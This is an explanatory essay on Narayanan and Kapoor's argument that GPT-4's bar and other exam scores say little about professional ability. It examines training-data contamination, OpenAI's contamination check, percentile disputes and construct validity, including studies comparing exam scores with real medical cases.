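# "Exam performance is not job performance": Narayanan and Kapoor on GPT-4's professional exams

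## OpenAI's exam results and the essay that answered them

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of a document, and people can use it to answer questions, write essays or produce code. GPT-4 accepted images and text and returned text. It followed GPT-3.5, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access first, with a cap on use, while developers joined a waitlist.

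OpenAI published its long *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) alongside the model. The report gives no model size and no details of the hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, omissions the company attributed to competition and safety. About the training data, OpenAI disclosed only that the text came partly from public sources such as the internet and partly from licensed ones, and that the vast majority of it ended in September 2021. That date is GPT-4's training cutoff, the point after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the data included a small amount of newer text. Nobody outside the company could check whether a particular text or exam question was in the data.

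What OpenAI did publish in quantity was scores.

### The exam table

AI developers compare models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, stress that the tasks and the rule together stand in for something else. A set of grade-school word problems, marked by whether the final answer matches, stands for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". OpenAI reported several benchmarks of this ordinary kind for GPT-4, but it gave first place to 34 results on tests written for people. A few of them show the range:

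| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers' licensing exam) | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile | 213, about 10th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163, about 88th percentile | 149, about 40th percentile |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 75% | 53% |
| GRE Writing (graduate school admission) | 4 of 6, about 54th percentile | 4 of 6, about 54th percentile |
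| AP English Literature (high school) | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 392, below 5th percentile | 260, below 5th percentile |

A score at the 90th percentile beats roughly nine in ten of the people who took the exam. GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor on the bar exam is the most striking result in the table. But GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on two of the writing-heavy tests, and it did very badly in programming contests, where it faced recent problems.

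Few of the 34 rows concern a profession. Most are school subjects, admission tests, science and mathematics competitions and coding puzzles, and the bar exam is the only licensing exam. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), often mentioned alongside the bar exam, is not in the table. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on official practice materials for the USMLE in a separate paper, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, dated six days after the launch. People who spoke of GPT-4 and "professional exams" in that first week were therefore mostly referring to the bar exam result.

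For most of the exams, OpenAI used the latest official papers it could find publicly or bought 2022–2023 practice exams. For multiple-choice sections, it showed the model some solved questions in a similar format, had it write an explanation for each new question, and took the chosen letter from that explanation. Staff usually adjusted their method on one exam of each type, then ran a second exam once for the score. The model answered each written question once. Outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers where writing quality counted, and OpenAI marked the other written answers using the official published guidelines. It then combined the parts into an overall score using the best public approximation of each exam's real formula, and looked up the percentile in published score distributions.

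OpenAI said that it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but that a minority of the questions had appeared in its training data. It therefore also ran a version of each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Narayanan and Kapoor later criticized the quality of this safeguard.

### How the bar exam was run

The bar exam followed a different procedure because OpenAI did not run it. Four collaborators from the legal technology company Casetext and from CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, ran the exam and described their method in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues).

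The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. Of its 400 points, 200 come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essays on points of law, and 80 from two practical tasks. In each practical task, the candidate uses a file of documents and a small library of legal sources to write a memo or something else a junior lawyer might write. Katz and colleagues took the essays and practical tasks from the July 2022 exam, which was held ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions were official ones from earlier exams, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners sells as a full-length practice test. They gave the model the written questions one sub-question at a time because it produced fuller answers that way.

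GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, against an average of about 68% for human test-takers. On the written parts it averaged 4.2 out of 6, and most states treat a 4 as a pass. Its total score was 297, or 298 with the best-performing prompt. OpenAI's table lists the 298.

Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a practicing attorney, graded GPT-4's bar exam essays against sample "good" answers that state bars publish. Peers who received blinded samples gave marks as high or higher. Katz and colleagues graded the practical tasks in a similar way, so 140 of GPT-4's 297 points rest largely on their own judgment. That matters less for whether GPT-4 passed. Passing scores range from 260 to 273 depending on the state, so the graders would have had to be too generous by more than 24 points for it to fail in the strictest one. The percentile is less certain. Katz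 and colleagues read it off a chart from one recent exam, and Martinez later disputed it in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024).

### What people made of the score

OpenAI wrote in the abstract of its report that GPT-4 shows "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" while being "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page uses the same two phrases, then gives the bar exam as an example of human-level performance.

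The example got much more attention than the caveat. Fortune (2023) reported the percentiles on launch day, and Martinez later wrote that perhaps no other GPT-4 capability got as much publicity as the bar exam score. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went much further than OpenAI, announcing in its March 15 press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), that the result proved an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Katz and colleagues were more careful in their paper, warning that GPT-4 might still invent sources or misread facts and recommending keeping a human in the loop.

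OpenAI had reported that a model did well on an exam. In its press release, the university took this to mean that the model could do the work the exam qualifies people to do, an inference that needs an argument.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Days after the launch, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to that step and criticized OpenAI for inviting it. Their AI Snake Oil essay, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, is subtitled "the wrong answer to the wrong question". Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was then a doctoral student at Princeton. He has since finished his degree and, according to his Princeton page, is about to join the faculty at Berkeley.

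Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter, and later a book, AI Snake Oil. They describe the project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications" already in use. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after an essay from that spring in which they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose effects arrive slowly as institutions adapt to them. The newsletter now has more than 90,000 readers. They reject the label of AI skeptics, though the old name makes it easy to assume they think AI does not work. The GPT-4 essay supports them on this more than its title would suggest.

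Narayanan and Kapoor begin with contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data. A model can do well on a contaminated test by reproducing memorized text instead of working out the answers. Their evidence comes from comparing results on older and newer programming problems, and they suspect that the exams may be contaminated too. They then turn to "a bigger problem", which is that language models solve problems differently from people. An exam that reveals something useful about a law graduate may therefore reveal much less about a model. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers want it to measure. For the bar exam, that ability would be something like readiness to serve clients. Finally, they recommend assessing AI's possible effects on a profession by studying real tasks and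 professionals who use the tools.

The two objections are independent, so anyone who argues from exam performance to job performance has to answer both. A new bar exam kept secret until the test would remove the worry about contamination, but it still might not measure in a model what it measures in a person. Even if exams did measure the same thing in both, a model would score too high on an exam that had leaked into its training data.

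The "wrong question" in the essay's title is how a model compares with a person on an exam, and the "wrong answer" is the score, which contamination may have inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot determine whether contamination affected the exam results as long as OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

"Exam performance is not job performance" summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's position but is not a quotation. They wrote that it's not like a lawyer's job is "to answer bar exam questions all day". Narayanan came closest to the summary in an interview with VentureBeat, where he advised against reading much into exam performance without evidence that it carries over to real-world tasks. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan later reused the sentence about the lawyer's job nearly word for word in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). *AI as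 Normal Technology* (2025), the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that gave the newsletter its new name, says the bar exam result "tells us remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law".

### What the essay does not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor call GPT-4 "genuinely exciting" and expect it to relieve professionals of tedious, low-stakes work. In their first paragraph, they ask what it will mean for lawyers and answer that they don't know. They argue that no one else can tell from the exam scores either.

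Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely dismiss exams for people. A reader asked in the comments whether their argument would make all standardized tests bogus, since plenty of people also cram for an exam and then do poorly at the job. They replied on AI as Normal Technology that critics have long made this complaint about human test-takers, and that the problem is worse for language models because they memorize orders of magnitude more than any person could. Since this is a difference of degree, their claim needs measurements to support it.

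They sometimes make stronger claims than this. The subtitle calls human benchmarks "meaningless for bots", while in the body they say only that the results reveal "very little" about how a model will handle a professional's real problems. Their reasoning supports the second claim but not the first. They also call the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". That forecast about jobs doesn't follow from their argument about exams, because a model can have an ability that a test measures poorly.

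Although OpenAI never wrote that GPT-4 could practice law and put the caveat about real-world scenarios in its first paragraph, Narayanan and Kapoor fault it mainly for relying so heavily on exams. They also fault it for checking too carelessly whether the model had already seen the questions.

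## Had GPT-4 already seen the questions?

Contamination inflates an exam score only if the model saw the questions and seeing them helped it answer. The evidence of this is much better for programming problems than for exams, because programming problems have publication dates.

### Programming problems before and after the cutoff

The website Codeforces runs programming contests and afterward makes the problems and competitors' solutions public, so a model trained on internet text may well have seen the older ones. Shortly after GPT-4's release, Horace He, who had helped build an earlier coding benchmark, tried the model on the site's easiest problems. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 185,000 chance that all ten successes fell on the older problems.

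That calculation assumes that the recent problems were no harder. Narayanan and Kapoor partly checked this in their AI Snake Oil essay by testing GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 and solved none from after September 12. Contest organizers are unlikely to have made easy problems much harder within a week, but GPT-4's training cutoff fell in that same month. When Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link. This shows that the training data included Codeforces material, though not that GPT-4 had memorized the solutions.

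In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger version of the comparison. They gathered 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also gathered 837 problems from Project Euler, a website of hard mathematical puzzles, and 72 of these were from after the cutoff. For each Codeforces problem, they had GPT-4 write a program and recorded the share of test cases the program passed. For Project Euler, they asked for just the answer, usually a single number.

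Old and new problems can differ in ways that have nothing to do with training data, so Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. If GPT-4 had trained on those copies, it should do better on the problems that people had copied most. For problems published after the cutoff, the number of copies should make no difference. They tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

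result ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence differ between the two periods. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. An odds ratio of 1 means that a factor has no effect on the odds.

| Odds ratio for GPT-4 | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GitHub presence | 1.045 | 1.000 |
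| Codeforces, difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 |
| Project Euler, GitHub presence | 1.478 | no problem solved |

For problems published before the training cutoff, each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub presence raised GPT-4's odds of passing by 4.5% on Codeforces and by 47.8% on Project Euler. After the cutoff, the effect on Codeforces disappeared. The effect on Project Euler could not be estimated because GPT-4 solved none of the later problems. People normally solve Project Euler problems by writing and running a program, but GPT-4 had to give the number directly, so it had probably memorized many of its correct answers to the older problems.

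The Codeforces effect is small, though, and counting names on GitHub is a rough way to measure what a model saw. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unobserved factor could have influenced both exposure and performance. To test memory directly, they also asked the models for the titles of numbered problems, and GitHub presence made no difference to the answers. GPT-4 had some ability to program, though it also relied a good deal on memory. It did better on easier Codeforces problems even after the cutoff, as human programmers do, and Roberts and colleagues took this as a sign that memorization didn't explain everything.

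Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI Snake Oil that none of this inflated the Codeforces rating OpenAI published, which came from ten recent contests. They were suspicious of the other tests, but they could not repeat the experiment on the exams because they knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date.

### OpenAI's search of the training data

OpenAI had the training data and could search it directly. Its check worked as follows:

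1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam question and the training text, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three random 50-character stretches of the question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three appears in the training text.
4. Work out the exam score again without the flagged questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "brittle" in AI Snake Oil, arguing that it would miss a question with its names and numbers changed. Whether it would depends on how many changes there are and how they are spread. For example, a question of roughly a hundred words, with 500 characters once spaces are removed, contains 451 possible stretches of 50 characters. If the training data holds a copy with one character changed near the middle, only 50 of those stretches include that character. The method misses the copy only if all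 three random picks come from those 50, and the chance of that is (50/451)³, or about 0.1%.

If a copy has a change every 100 characters, about half of the stretches include one, so the check misses the copy roughly one time in eight. If it has a change every 50 characters, every stretch includes one and the check always misses the copy. These figures describe an imaginary question, not OpenAI's data, but they show where the charge holds. The check would almost always catch a copy with one altered number, but it would miss a full paraphrase or a copy with a word changed in every line.

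Narayanan and Kapoor preferred embedding distances, which compare texts through numerical representations of their meaning. They admitted that there is no objective threshold for when two texts are too similar. OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss matches because of small differences in the text, and could raise false alarms because it ignored the answers and sometimes the multiple-choice options. For example, a passage from a famous novel could trigger a match even if the exam's questions about it were not in the data. OpenAI did not search the much smaller dataset that it used to tune the model with human feedback.

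OpenAI's search turned up one accident, in which parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, got into the training data. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. Every BIG-bench file contained a marker so that AI developers could exclude the file from training, but Roberts and colleagues point out that such a marker works only if developers look for it.

The exam results were evidence against the suspicion. OpenAI flagged 39 of the LSAT's 100 multiple-choice questions. When it removed them, the score of the GPT-4 version without image input rose from 161 to 167. GPT-4 had answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others, whereas a model reciting answers would be expected to do better on the flagged ones. The gap was in the same direction but much smaller on the largest question set in the table, the 1,080 questions of the Medical Knowledge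 Self-Assessment Program, where GPT-4 answered 73% of the flagged questions correctly and 75% of the rest. Across the exams, the differences went in both directions, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results.

The comparison is inconclusive because nobody established that the flagged and unflagged questions were equally hard, or that the unflagged ones were unseen. The flagged LSAT questions may have been harder, in which case memory could have raised GPT-4's accuracy on them from, say, 50% to 64% and still left it below its accuracy on the rest. If the search missed paraphrased copies, OpenAI was partly comparing seen questions with other seen questions. OpenAI could make no comparison for GRE Writing because it had flagged both essay prompts. The search makes word-for-word copies an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but it is much weaker evidence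 against paraphrased ones.

### Which bar exam questions were new

OpenAI flagged 0% of the bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their AI Snake Oil essay that this exam was an exception to OpenAI's use of public exam papers. They inferred from Casetext's and Stanford's involvement that the collaborators had conducted a fresh exam. The essay opens with the bar exam, but contamination is therefore a weaker objection to that result than to most of the others. A copy-paste error removed the footnotes from the emailed version, so newsletter subscribers would not have seen the concession there.

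The footnote is right about the essays and practical tasks, which dated from after GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, but wrong about the multiple-choice questions, which came from earlier bar exams. Katz and colleagues cite a 2021 announcement for the practice test that collected those questions, so the test may have come out before the cutoff. The examiners charged for it, so the questions are less likely to have been in web text, but they could have been.

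Without memorization, GPT-4 would have failed in the strictest state only if its multiple-choice score had dropped from 157 points to below 133, assuming its written score stayed the same. Katz and colleagues equate 62% accuracy with about 136 points, so GPT-4's accuracy would have had to fall from 75.7% to around 60%. Memorization would therefore have had to account for about 30 of its correct answers. That seems unlikely, since no questions were flagged, although a smaller effect could still have raised the percentile.

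Contamination is an especially poor explanation for GPT-4's results on the two practical tasks. Their legal sources come from an imaginary jurisdiction, and the instructions tell candidates to read even familiar-looking cases as if they were new. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but it mostly kept to the supplied materials.

### Medical questions behind a paywall

Nori and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, took more care over contamination. They bought 2,173 USMLE self-assessment questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners. They also used 376 sample questions that anyone can download, although parts of their paper describe all the material as purchased. Given five solved examples, GPT-4 got 86.7% right on both sets. If it had memorized many of the free questions, it should have done better on them, unless they were harder. They probably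 weren't, since GPT-3.5 scored about five points higher on the free set.

Nori and colleagues also tested for memorization using a method that requires no access to the training data. They split each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half, and had it write a continuation as long as the second, which they compared with the real text character by character. On SQuAD 2.0, a public dataset of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4 reproduced the missing half almost perfectly 17% of the time. On the USMLE questions, its continuations never reached a 50% overlap with the real text.

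A near-perfect continuation is good evidence that a model has memorized a text, but a failed one is weak evidence that the model never saw it. Nori and colleagues say the probe has "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that its positive results are reliable but nobody knows how many memorized texts it misses. If all of SQuAD was in GPT-4's training data, the probe missed more than four in five of its questions. A model could also remember the right answer, or a discussion of the case on a student forum, without being able to recite the question. The paywall and the probe together make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the purchased questions word for word. In an update to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the paywall made memorization less likely.

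### Reworded questions

Outsiders can also test for memorization by changing a question's wording. A model that has memorized the original may fail when the details change, while a person who understands the problem should still solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had altered details of a question from a business-school exam. The changes would not have fooled a person, but they fooled ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to see a more elaborate experiment of this kind. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 and reported in the comments that it answered correctly every time. One question in a brief trial proves little about exams in general, but Mitchell's question was the essay's only example of sensitivity to wording, and the failure came from the older model.

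Reddy and Karmakar ran a larger test in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). They reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In one version, they replaced the names of key things with indirect descriptions. Across six models, accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%.

The evidence is thin, though the result looks like a serious problem for anyone relying on exam-style law questions. Reddy and Karmakar used only about 17 law questions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy across all subjects did not drop. An indirect description can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen the original, and Reddy and Karmakar did not test the reworded questions on people. Their tables also give different averages for the models'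 accuracy on the original questions, 61.5% in one and 66.0% in another. The result is a reason to run a better experiment, with matched difficulty and human test-takers.

### Exams written after the models

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues qualified the argument about dates. A sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff strongly implies contamination, but the absence of a drop does not rule it out. A company may keep tuning a model after its cutoff, and the tuning data could include exam questions that users have typed into ChatGPT. Unpublished exams are the safest, because published questions can end up in a later model's training data. The July 2022 bar essays were new to GPT-4, but a model with a later cutoff may have trained on them and their sample answers.

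Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, ran an exam of this kind in Thailand. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote new essay questions on civil and commercial law, and reference answers to them, before anyone sat the exam. The candidates were 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the bar, and eight AI models without search or other tools. The researchers copied the AI models' answers into the same booklets the people used, then shuffled all the booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines.

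The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best person. Three of the eight models reached the usual pass mark of 15, as did 15 of the 42 people. These results show that models can write bar-style essays about as well as typical candidates, and in the best cases much better, when they cannot have seen the questions. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues used only three questions, so one hard question could change a model's total a lot. GPT-5.4 Pro got 7 out of 10 on two of them and 2 on the other. The results also don't show how GPT-4 would have done in 2023.

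GPT-4 failed on new programming problems, but more recent systems can solve such problems. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems and a version of Google's Gemini solved ten. The organizers had written the problems for the event, so neither system could have memorized the solutions. Horace He's experiment is still good evidence about GPT-4, but it doesn't show that language models in general can solve only problems they have already seen.

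## Does a human exam measure the same thing in a model?

A model that does well on new exam questions may still do the job badly. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this a deeper problem than contamination. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In people, the skills that an exam samples tend to go with wider skills that it leaves out, so a person's score is informative about how they will do at work.
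2. A model has read so many near-identical questions that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs.
3. Professional exams, and the bar exam especially, give too much weight to knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at.
4. A model's score therefore doesn't carry over to professional work in the way a person's does.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the general point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity for bots. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who were interested in traits like depression that, unlike temperature, nobody can measure directly.

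Skills that usually go together in people don't always go together in a machine. Schoolchildren who do arithmetic quickly and accurately are usually good at mathematics in general, but a pocket calculator gets every sum right and can't set up a word problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's real tasks. A model trained on old exams could therefore answer new questions through shallow reasoning rather than memorization, and look more useful than it is.

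The bar examiners' head of assessment took a similar view of how much knowledge matters. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, Oranje (2023) wrote that he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, because anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world should be able to work out the answers. A model can draw on much of its training text during the exam, whereas people sit it without books.

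In *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*, an announcement from a German law school where Katz also works, Katz's side takes the opposing view that the exam "demonstrates the kind of skills that lawyers need in the real world". That fairly describes the two practical tasks, but they carry only a fifth of the points. Half the points come from multiple-choice questions, which candidates must answer at a rate of one every 108 seconds. Kapoor and colleagues note that complaints of this kind have already led to a restructuring of the bar exam and to proposals for licensing lawyers through real-world training.

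### What a score predicts about a person

Suppose that exam scores and later job performance have a correlation of 0.4 among people. (This figure is only an illustration.) A correlation of 0 would mean that the score is no help in predicting performance, and 1 would mean that it predicts performance perfectly. If both follow a bell curve, the best prediction is

predicted performance = 0.4 × exam score

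where both are in standard deviations above or below the average. A score at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average. The prediction is then 0.51, or about the 70th percentile. Individuals vary a lot around it, and about 29% of people with that score would be below average at the job.

The 0.4 would have to come from a study of people, so it would reflect how reasoning, diligence and years of training affect both their exam results and their work. It would not be a basis for predicting from a model's exam score how well the model would do the work. For that, researchers would have to test many models on both the exam and the work.

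Even for people, the evidence on licensing exams is mixed. The best of it comes from medicine. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients whom 1,744 physicians treated in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019 for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. After adjusting for patient, physician and hospital characteristics, the researchers found that a USMLE score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%).

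About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is roughly 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients. That matters in a health system, but it is little help in judging any one doctor. Training at a medical school outside the United States was associated with a larger difference, 17% lower odds of death. Abulela and colleagues did the study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in the exam looking useful. But they could include only people who had passed, which they point out probably made the link look weaker than it is.

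Supervisors' ratings of young doctors are less clearly related to exam scores. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on the first two steps of the exam and measures such as internship supervisors' ratings. It also cites a study of first-year internal medicine residents that found no correlation with first-step scores, and a study of emergency medicine residents that found a marginal benefit from higher second-step scores.

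### GPT-4's rank among different groups of people

The percentile that made the bar exam result famous depends on who else took the exam. The examiners publish no percentiles. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and his collaborators took their figure from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Many people who fail in July try again in February, and they tend to score lower. In the latest Illinois exams when the story ran, 68% of candidates passed in July and 43% in February.

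Martinez, then a doctoral student at MIT, kept GPT-4's score of 298 but compared it with different groups. He first compared it with people who took a July exam, using a chart from Illinois. He then estimated the scores of first-time test-takers, who averaged 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice part, according to the examiners. The examiners scale the written part to match, so he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He estimated the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate, assuming a bell curve. To approximate practicing lawyers, he then removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score.

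| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

In his summary, Martinez puts GPT-4's overall score at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but in his results he puts it at the 45th. The 45th fits his method better. Of every 100 first-time takers, he estimates that about 30 score below 270 and that GPT-4 beats 62. Those 62 include the 30 who fail, so GPT-4 beats 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46%.

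None of these groups is right for every purpose. Martinez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, preferred first-time takers in general, and people who passed for comparing GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Anyone who took "top 10%" to mean the top 10% of lawyers was badly misled. But even for people, a high rank above the passing score doesn't mean much, because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

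Martinez calculated the 15th percentile for the written parts by removing all written scores below 135 and ranking GPT-4's 140 among the rest. This excluded some people who passed the exam, because a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank.

GPT-4 still did much better on multiple-choice questions than on writing in every comparison. This gap fits the argument that the exam rewards knowledge, since a multiple-choice question includes the right answer and the candidate has to recognize it. The gap also fits GPT-4's poor results on the school and graduate admission tests that involve writing. But if knowledge were the whole explanation, GPT-4 should have done worst on the practical tasks, where candidates are given the law and have to use it. Katz and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers to those tasks at 4.2 out of 6,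 the same as its essays.

The written marks are also uncertain. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz and his co-author had neither the guide nor that training. Martinez estimates that if they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's written score would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

When Martinez reran the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 answered 75.6% correctly, close to the original 75.7%. But the score depended on the prompt. It fell to 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and rose to 79.5% with solved examples and a tailored prompt. Among first-time takers, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

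Katz and Bommarito told Reuters they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. Neither reason accounts for the repeat takers in February. Martinez accepts that GPT-4 passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual threshold. His correction makes the result less impressive, but it leaves open whether a score at any percentile means the same thing for a model as for a person.

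### Is the reasoning shallow?

GPT-4's answers on the bar exam had already provided some evidence against the claim about shallow reasoning. One of the practical tasks concerned a marriage and two imaginary states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law governed the annulment. It also correctly concluded that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not dispose of property outside Franklin, because the court had no jurisdiction over the wife. ChatGPT got both points wrong. Katz and colleagues also found errors in GPT-4's essays. For example, it miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and gave a wrong answer about a federal court's jurisdiction.

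The claim is much harder to defend for current models. In 2026, mathematicians used AI to settle problems that had been open for decades or longer. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib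 communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new proof, which Claude couldn't have recalled because nobody had written it down. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words the article quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but his guidance doesn't mean that Claude was recalling the proof. So "shallow reasoning" is wrong as a general description of what language models do.

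A narrower objection still holds, because a model that can reason deeply may still answer a familiar exam question from memory, and nobody can tell from the score whether it did. The proofs also don't change what the bar exam tests. A lawyer has to find out what a client wants and decide which facts to look into, while exam candidates start with the facts and the question. A model that reasons better will probably be better at those tasks too, but that has to be measured separately.

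### A medical exam against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tried to measure this for medicine. They matched questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of USMLE-style multiple-choice questions, to patient records from a large academic hospital. For a question whose answer was a particular drug or diagnosis, they retrieved ten physician notes that listed that answer under "Assessment and Plan". They then tested whether models that got the question right also got the ten matching cases right.

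| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matching questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam questions, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 was second from last on the questions and first on the cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but the figures in their table give a correlation of about −0.06, which is close to zero.

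Seven models are far too few for a reliable correlation. A standard 95% interval around −0.06 runs from roughly −0.78 to 0.73, which allows for a strong relationship in either direction. Leaving out GPT-4 changes the correlation to about 0.18. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% score partly reflects missing answers. The tests also differed in format because only the exam questions came with answer choices, and accuracy on MedQA fell when the researchers added more choices. The real notes mentioned far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision.

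The last column is more favorable to the exam than Alaa and colleagues conclude. They say a model is little more accurate on cases whose exam question it answered correctly than on the cases overall. But the overall figure includes those same cases. If each question counts equally, we can subtract them to get the model's accuracy on the rest. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the cases right when it had answered the exam question correctly, and roughly 9% when it hadn't. Orpomed got 38% and about 11%, while GPT-4 showed hardly any difference, with 29% and 26%. For some models, then, an exam question was a decent test of whether the model could use that particular piece of knowledge, even though the total score was a poor guide to which model to choose.

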